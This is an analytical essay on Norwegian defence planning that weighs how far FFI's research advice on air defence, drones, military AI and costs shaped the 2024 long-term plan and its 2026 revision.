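Much of Skjelland and colleagues' answer concerns cost. When there are few attacks, they accept the argument that a defender should compare the cost of a missile with the damage the drone would do, rather than with the cost of the drone. A missile that costs fifty times as much as the drone (the number is invented) is still cheap compared with the damage to a power station. They don't accept this argument when there are many attacks, because an enemy who can send hundreds of drones will exhaust the defender's money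 or missiles first, however valuable the power station is.

They therefore want the layers to differ in price as well as range, with expensive missiles for advanced threats such as ballistic missiles and cheaper weapons for simple drones. The layers should also be *integrated*, with all the systems sharing the same picture of the airspace, so that operators can choose a suitable weapon for each target. This makes communications part of air defence, since a cheap weapon is of little use if its crew does not know a drone is coming.

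Ukraine shows how much air defence can improve during a war. According to Diesen and colleagues, Ukraine at first stopped at most about 10 percent of Russian cruise missiles. By late 2022, after receiving Western systems including NASAMS, the Ukrainians said that they regularly shot down 75 to 80 percent. These figures cover only cruise missiles, so they do not show whether Ukraine could afford to defend itself in the same way against cheap drones.

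### AI in the Armed Forces

Some Norwegian units have long used AI to find and identify objects or signals in amounts of data too large for people to go through by hand, such as satellite images and continuous video. The Armed Forces are also adopting systems for translation, searching for information and producing text.

FFI expects AI to matter most in intelligence and surveillance, cyber security, and logistics. In intelligence and surveillance, it sees "low-hanging fruit" in automatically interpreting data from existing and future equipment. AI can also help intelligence staff use open sources and help drones operate with little communication. In cyber security, AI has shown promise in detecting attacks.

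For narrow military tasks, Skjelland and colleagues preferred specialised models to the broad models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because the specialised models needed fewer resources and performed better. They made that comparison in early 2025 and warned that nobody could know the state of the field even three or four years ahead. The preference may therefore become outdated while the equipment the Armed Forces buy is still in use.

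The benefits depend on several conditions:

- **Data:** the Armed Forces must collect and store their data systematically, because better data makes better systems. The sector had begun work on a data policy, but FFI expected no effect until the sector had carried out its plans.
- **Networks:** the Armed Forces need concrete, measurable requirements for their communications infrastructure, and money to meet them over time.
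- **Skills:** developers, users and leaders all need to know more about AI, partly so that they can recognise tasks for which it is unsuitable.
- **Trust:** the sector has committed itself to principles for responsible AI, which include explainability, reliability and clear responsibility.

To show how seriously other countries take AI, FFI cites American military AI projects worth 4.3 billion dollars and an estimate that China was spending at least 1.6 billion in 2021. It gives no figure for what Norway should spend. It mainly proposes that the defence sector consider how to secure deep, up-to-date expertise that is easy to call on, and adds that most Norwegian expertise in military AI is at FFI. That may well be true, but FFI also stands to gain if the ministry acts on the advice.

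### The legal check

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The requirement applies whether or not the weapon uses AI. The duty falls on the state, but FFI helps develop weapons, and for 2026 Forsvarsdepartementet has asked it to report its routines for such reviews.

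Autonomy makes the review harder because the reviewer has to consider when a drone's use would be illegal, and by FFI's definition nobody can test everything an autonomous drone might do. One solution is to approve the drone only for limited uses, such as attacking warships in an area without civilian traffic. The reviewer then has to know whether the drone will stay within those limits if its sensors fail or the enemy deceives them.

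Frequent updates add to the problem. Kvernland-Berg (2026) cites a newer FFI report on the war from 2024 to 2026, in which Sverre Diesen describes improvement cycles for autonomous systems that last weeks rather than years. A new battery would hardly require another legal review, but new software that changes how a drone recognises targets might, and a review that takes months would not keep up with such frequent changes.

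International rules offer limited guidance. States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2013 without reaching a clear consensus. When FFI published its analysis in February 2025, about 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, including every NATO member except Norway. The Norwegian defence sector's own principles are almost identical to NATO's, and Skjelland and colleagues do not explain why Norway had not endorsed the declaration.

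### Replace or supplement?

FFI's analysts broadly want Norway to combine cheap unmanned systems with expensive crewed platforms. They disagree with those who think the unmanned systems will soon make the crewed platforms obsolete.

On land, an FPV drone can wait for a target and then hit it precisely, but it cannot replace artillery when soldiers need heavy fire over an area. Yuri Baluyevsky, a former chief of the Russian general staff, thinks the tank is outdated as the core of an army. Diesen and colleagues think new technology and tactics can make movement possible again, although armies will probably have to change a great deal.

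The researchers write that crewed vessels remain the main vessels for anti-submarine warfare for now. Large ships also have tasks outside a major war. The researchers argue that such ships must either be cheap enough to lose or be very well protected, and that a mix of both is probably best. Norway has chosen protection for its new frigates. Norway and Britain have agreed to develop an air defence upgrade for their 13 future Type 26 frigates, according to Militarnyi's *UK to Share Type 26 Frigate Technology With Norway* (2026).

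The best argument against FFI's position is Ukraine's success in driving the Russian fleet out of the western Black Sea without any major warships. Ukraine used missiles, drones and mines, many of which cost a tiny fraction of the price of a ship. If Norway mainly needs to stop Russia from using Norwegian coastal waters, it could perhaps do the same and avoid buying several large vessels. Drones also improve within weeks, while a frigate takes years to build and has to last for decades. Countermeasures will improve too, but a drone that no longer works is easier to replace than a frigate.

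Calling drones a supplement is also convenient when money is short. FFI estimates that the plan is already over budget, so Norway cannot add large numbers of drones to everything it intends to buy unless it finds more money or gives something up.

How much Norway should give up depends partly on whether Ukraine's experience applies to Norway. *Lessons That Transfer*, a Dutch study of European land forces by Sweijs, Feldhusen and colleagues, warns that not every lesson from the war will apply in future conflicts. The same caution is reasonable at sea. The Black Sea is small and enclosed, and Turkey has closed the straits to Russian warships that might have replaced those lost there. In the Norwegian Sea, small drones would have to travel further and cope with high waves, ice and long winter nights. Russia's submarines there would also be much harder to find than the surface ships Ukraine attacked.

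Diesen and colleagues nevertheless rate the lesson about surface drones as highly transferable, because coastal waters would matter in a war between Norway and Russia. This is a good reason to expect drones to be useful among the islands and fjords, but it doesn't show how they would perform far out at sea in January. Norway could test this in trials costing far less than a frigate.

The case for replacing ships is therefore strongest near the coast, where land-based missiles, mines and drones could do some of the work ships do now. It is much weaker for hunting submarines in the open ocean. FFI found that Norway could manage with fewer standardised vessels, so Norway could replace some ships even if it keeps the frigates.

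## What FFI's advice has changed in force structure and procurement

Nearly everyone who plans Norway's defence wants better air defence, so a decision to buy more of it is weak evidence of FFI's influence. A useful test of influence requires that FFI recommended a measure before the government adopted it, and that no other adviser or event explains the choice equally well.

The test is hard to pass. It misses cases in which FFI and the Chief of Defence recommended the same thing and both influenced the decision, as well as advice that stopped a bad idea before anyone proposed it. But FFI publishes so many recommendations that, under a looser test, it would get credit for every decision it agreed with.

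### The decisions of 2024

The Storting decided in 2024 to renew the navy with at least five frigates, six submarines and up to 28 standardised vessels. It also wanted more NASAMS batteries and long-range air defence. On land, the plan included a northern brigade with four mechanised battalions, a new brigade in Finnmark and another in the south. The Storting also asked the government for a drone strategy.

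The Chief of Defence's 2023 advice explains most of this. His priorities, which Forsvarsdepartementet reproduces in a figure, were repairing weaknesses in the existing force; air defence; long-range precision weapons; the surface fleet; and a larger force. Each has a counterpart in the plan. FFI may have contributed, since he chaired the council for its Defence Analysis while preparing his advice. But FFI's detailed criticism cannot have influenced the plan, because it came in February 2025, after the vote.

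### Whom the government credits in the 2026 revision

The revision is a better test because FFI had published its criticism a year earlier. On 27 March 2026 the government proposed more money and a longer plan, along with cuts and delays to make room for its top priorities. All nine parties in the Storting announced an agreement on 3 June, according to *Parliament agrees on new defense plan* (Norway's News in English, 2026). The committee on foreign affairs and defence, on which all nine parties sit, then unanimously recommended changes to several of the proposals.

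The government writes that it gave weight to the Chief of Defence's assessments, and it names him for several specific choices.

| Government proposal, March 2026 | Adviser named | Committee's response |
|---|---|---|
| Buy no national long-range surveillance drones | Chief of Defence | Accepted |
| Merge the logistics and medical organisations | Chief of Defence | Accepted |
| Postpone helicopters for the Army and special forces to 2032 | Chief of Defence | Start buying them in 2030 |
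| Cut Home Guard exercises | Chief of Defence | Keep the original training funds |
| Start four new NASAMS batteries a year later | None | Left unchanged |
| Postpone the start of long-range air defence from 2029 to 2033 | None | Rejected |
| Cut research and development | None | Partly reversed |

The committee reversed two savings supported by the Chief of Defence, the adviser who had received the most public credit. FFI had criticised the 2024 plan for giving everything priority. The government tried to rank its measures, but the parties then restored several of them. According to Stortinget, the parties will pay for this with 6.15 billion kroner in new money, 2.36 billion in efficiency savings and 6.26 billion moved from other parts of the plan.

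The government mentions FFI mainly as a research organisation. FFI studied how to collect data on defence research and recommended a digital library of research results. It is also one of several places where the defence sector experiments with technology. The government does not credit FFI with any decision about force structure.

The clearest credit to FFI's advice comes from the committee, on where FFI should locate its own offices. FFI had judged Tromsø the most suitable centre for its planned research in the north because of recruitment, other research institutions and local business. The committee cites this assessment and concludes that FFI should have a research department there. Even here, regional politics could explain the choice, since the committee also formally asks the government to place some FFI posts at Andøya.

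### Making the existing force work

FFI recommended in 2025 that Norway make the existing force work before filling gaps and expanding. By then the Storting had adopted a plan that put critical weaknesses first, and the Chief of Defence had made them a priority in 2023. FFI's 2025 advice therefore cannot be the source of this principle, though it could have affected how seriously the government followed the principle.

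The government has followed FFI's advice to some extent. In the 2025 and 2026 budgets it strengthened operations at the expense of planned growth in investment. In the revision it proposes more ammunition, puts maintenance of important infrastructure ahead of new buildings, and delays much of the southern brigade so that existing units can come first. FFI had warned that the plan might underestimate operating costs. But Forsvarsdepartementet attributes the pressure on operations to more immediate causes, saying that old equipment needed more maintenance, the forces trained more, and military pay rose faster than the limits for state employees. The ministry would probably have had to find money for these costs whatever FFI wrote.

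The parties agree with the principle but did not follow it in every decision. They added 5.1 billion kroner to operating budgets through 2036. They also moved a small part of the extra ammunition money planned for later years to other purposes, partly because prices were high and nobody yet knew when some of the new weapons would need ammunition. The ministry had just rated the force's endurance unsatisfactory, with ammunition among the shortages.

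### Air defence

FFI found that the plan's main gap was in air defence and called for a mix of cheap and expensive weapons. The government now proposes to start with the cheaper ones by bringing forward counter-drone and short-range systems. Norway has already bought counter-drone systems for the air bases at Ørland and Evenes.

This order fits FFI's advice, but the war in Ukraine explains it at least as well, and the government cites the war. Long delivery times and rising prices also make it easier to start with short-range systems.

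The proposed delays to NASAMS and long-range air defence went against FFI's finding because they would prolong the main gap FFI had identified. The committee accepted the NASAMS delay but refused to delay long-range air defence until 2033. It wants the government to present purchase options in spring 2027 and request an investment decision in spring 2028.

FFI's analysis supports the committee's position but is probably not the reason for it. The committee was defending a decision the Storting had made in 2024, and it cited the security situation and the wars in Ukraine and Iran as reasons for urgency. NATO also expects Norway to provide more ground-based air defence. The parties have not yet funded an early purchase. The Storting lists 100 million kroner a year for 2029 and 2030 and 200 million a year for 2031 and 2032, mainly for training and building expertise. The committee acknowledges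 that the real cost could be much higher and says the budget would then have to change.

### Money

The government proposed about 115 billion kroner more for 2025–2036, which would bring the total to 1,848 billion in 2026 prices. The parties raised the total to 1,854 billion. FFI had estimated a shortfall of 78 billion in 2024 prices, or roughly 83 billion after the price adjustment the committee uses for the whole plan. The increase would therefore have covered FFI's main estimate if costs had stayed at their early 2025 level, but they have risen since.

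The budget looks tighter in the early years. FFI expected investment to exceed its budget by 97 billion kroner by 2030, or about 103 billion in 2026 prices, while the government proposed adding only 31 billion by then. The figures are not fully comparable, because the government also changed the timing of several purchases. Still, the difference helps explain why the government had to postpone some projects even as it increased the budget.

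FFI warned early that the money would not be enough, but a government can respond to a shortfall by adding money or by buying less. At the 2025 NATO summit in The Hague, the allies agreed to spend at least 3.5 percent of gross domestic product on defence by 2035, which gave Norway a separate reason to add money. The Ministry of Defence says that the new budget path puts Norway on course for that target and allows it to keep its plans for frigates, submarines and long-range fire. FFI's cost estimate may have helped the ministry see how much those plans would cost, but the NATO commitment explains the decision to spend more at least as well.

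The first budget after the agreement roughly follows the revised plan. Waagbø and Sveen (2026) reported in *Her drysses det forsvarspenger i statsbudsjettet* on 7 October that the government was proposing an increase of 6.5 billion kroner for 2027. The original plan had an increase of 4.2 billion for that year, which the revision raised to 6.2 billion, both in 2026 prices.

### Flexibility

The government also wants to extend the plan to 2040 and state more of its long-term goals as effects and abilities. To give an invented example, a goal might be to keep a stretch of sea under continuous surveillance rather than to buy eight drones. The ministry could then switch from drones to satellites without asking the Storting to rewrite the plan. The stated reasons for setting goals this way are that the plan covers more years, the world is less predictable, and decisions have to be made faster.

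FFI called for plans that focus more on capabilities in 2020, and for more freedom of action in 2025. The government adopted much the same idea in 2026, which is the best case for FFI's influence on the plan itself.

The government credits the Chief of Defence, who also recommended the change. He may have got the idea from FFI, or he may have wanted more control over how his organisation spends its money. Governments had also promised more continuous planning long before this revision. FFI gave its advice before the government acted, but its role is hard to separate from that of the Chief of Defence.

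Flexibility could matter for the standardised vessels. The Ministry of Defence keeps the upper limit of 28 but says that the number, mix and pace of delivery must fit the project's budget. Norway may therefore buy fewer than 28, as FFI thought possible, but because of the price rather than FFI's scenarios.

The Storting may also limit the government's freedom. The committee wants more detailed defence budgets from 2028 and more precise reports on major projects, and it set its own starting year for the helicopter purchase. It has good reason to, because broad goals make it harder for a parliament to tell whether a government has kept its promises.

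### Drones, electronic warfare and AI

The government proposes more money for drones, autonomy and electronic warfare. FFI had already found serious shortcomings in electronic warfare and studied what Norway could learn from Ukraine, so its advice came first here too. But the government has many other sources of lessons from Ukraine, including its military support for the country and cooperation with Ukrainian industry, so it probably would have recognised the importance of drones without FFI's advice.

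The Storting asked for a drone strategy in 2024, months before FFI recommended what it should cover. FFI could therefore have influenced the content of the resulting strategy of 1 December 2025, but not the decision to write it. Forsvarsdepartementet describes the strategy as a set of proposals for how each service can adopt drones as the technology develops, for tasks that include surveillance, defending territory and protecting infrastructure.

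Six months later the committee wanted to go faster. It asked for a separate unit, set up in 2026, to run a drone programme across the services, decide which drones the force needs and coordinate the strategy's measures. The parties agreed on 100 million kroner for 2027, 300 million a year from 2028 and 325 million a year from 2032 to 2036. The total of 2.9 billion is about 0.16 percent of the whole plan, though the services also buy drones from other budgets. The committee stresses that drones must work with other equipment and cannot necessarily replace it. FFI holds the same view, but so do many others, and the committee does not attribute it to FFI.

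The decision against national long-range surveillance drones is more surprising, because FFI had been particularly interested in them, as well as in satellites. The government expects satellites and possible cooperation with Britain to do much of what the Norwegian drones would have done. It will also stay in NATO's surveillance drone programme. Relying on these alternatives is compatible with FFI's focus on capabilities rather than equipment, but the government attributes the decision to the Chief of Defence.

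The Armed Forces have also set up a centre for AI and data in the Cyber Defence, the branch responsible for military networks, and the government wants to continue expanding it. FFI had advised the sector to secure this kind of expertise, most of which was at FFI. The centre may meet the need FFI described, but it could also make the Armed Forces less dependent on FFI.

### Influence through the Chief of Defence

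The government probably credits FFI with less influence than it has. FFI also advises the Chief of Defence, partly in classified reports. In its 2026 letter to FFI, the Ministry of Defence refers to FFI's "integrated role" with the Armed Forces in developing the force structure. For example, the Chief of Defence could have rejected the surveillance drones because of an FFI comparison with satellites, and the public would see only his recommendation.

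However, the public would see the same thing if the Chief of Defence had ignored FFI. Secrecy explains why evidence of influence might be missing, but it doesn't show that FFI influenced him. Someone with access to FFI's classified reports and drafts of his advice could check whether he changed his mind after reading the reports, but outsiders can only compare what he and FFI have published. They will have even less to compare if he stops delivering a full military advice before each plan, as he has suggested.

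### From trials to purchases

FFI can also influence what Norway buys by developing technology, testing it with soldiers and helping companies turn it into products. The Ministry of Defence (Forsvarsdepartementet) wants more of this. In its 2026 letter, the ministry asks FFI to take technology from the laboratory to realistic trials, work with industry and the Armed Forces throughout a system's life, and reduce the risk of delays, cost overruns and poor performance before and during procurement.

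The ministry's measures of success are less informative about purchases. FFI must count the technologies it has demonstrated or tested, report what happens to them next and assess the effect. The only indicator for the goal of faster and better investment is how much work FFI devotes to priority technologies, so FFI could do well on it without speeding up any purchases.

NASAMS, which FFI's engineers helped develop, is the clearest example of FFI's work leading to an order. Norway has ordered replacements for the NASAMS equipment it gave to Ukraine, signed contracts for two simulators, and plans to buy new radars. FFI's engineers influenced which system Norway bought more than whether it bought one, because Norway needed air defence anyway and could have bought a foreign system. Without them, Norway might not have had a system of its own to choose.

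This kind of influence takes decades, so NASAMS is poor evidence that FFI can bring new drones into service quickly. More organisations also share this work with FFI than before. The Army has an innovation programme and a drone programme, and the navy's coastal rangers test unmanned systems at sea. The ministry also wants FFI to help other research organisations take part in classified defence research.

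FFI's advice can have little visible effect on procurement, as one large Army purchase shows. FFI had urged the sector to first examine the risk of bad investments. A year later, in the revision, the government asked the Storting to approve 19.7 billion kroner for combat and support vehicles, including about 80 new infantry fighting vehicles. The committee supported the purchase.

Forsvarsdepartementet argues that the project is less risky because it mostly uses familiar technology. Such technology makes the vehicles more likely to arrive and work as intended, but it can still become outdated, which was FFI's other concern. The government may have considered this in classified studies. In public, it justifies the vehicles by the protection, mobility and firepower they give the brigades, and it bases the cost limit on an external quality review. NATO has also asked Norway to prioritise a heavy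 brigade, which explains the purchase more directly than anything FFI has published.

The government's proposed research cuts are even harder to reconcile with FFI's advice. FFI has long recommended steady investment in promising technology, and the government says that the sector must innovate faster. Yet the government proposed cutting the sector's total research and development spending by about 300 million kroner a year to pay for higher priorities. It told the committee that it had not decided which research to cut and could not work out the consequences for innovation.

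The committee objected to the contradiction, but the parties restored only 300 million kroner in total over 2031–2036, according to Stortinget. That is about as much as the government proposed to cut in a single year. Some of the restored money may go to drones, autonomy and electronic warfare. How much FFI will lose depends on which research the government cuts.
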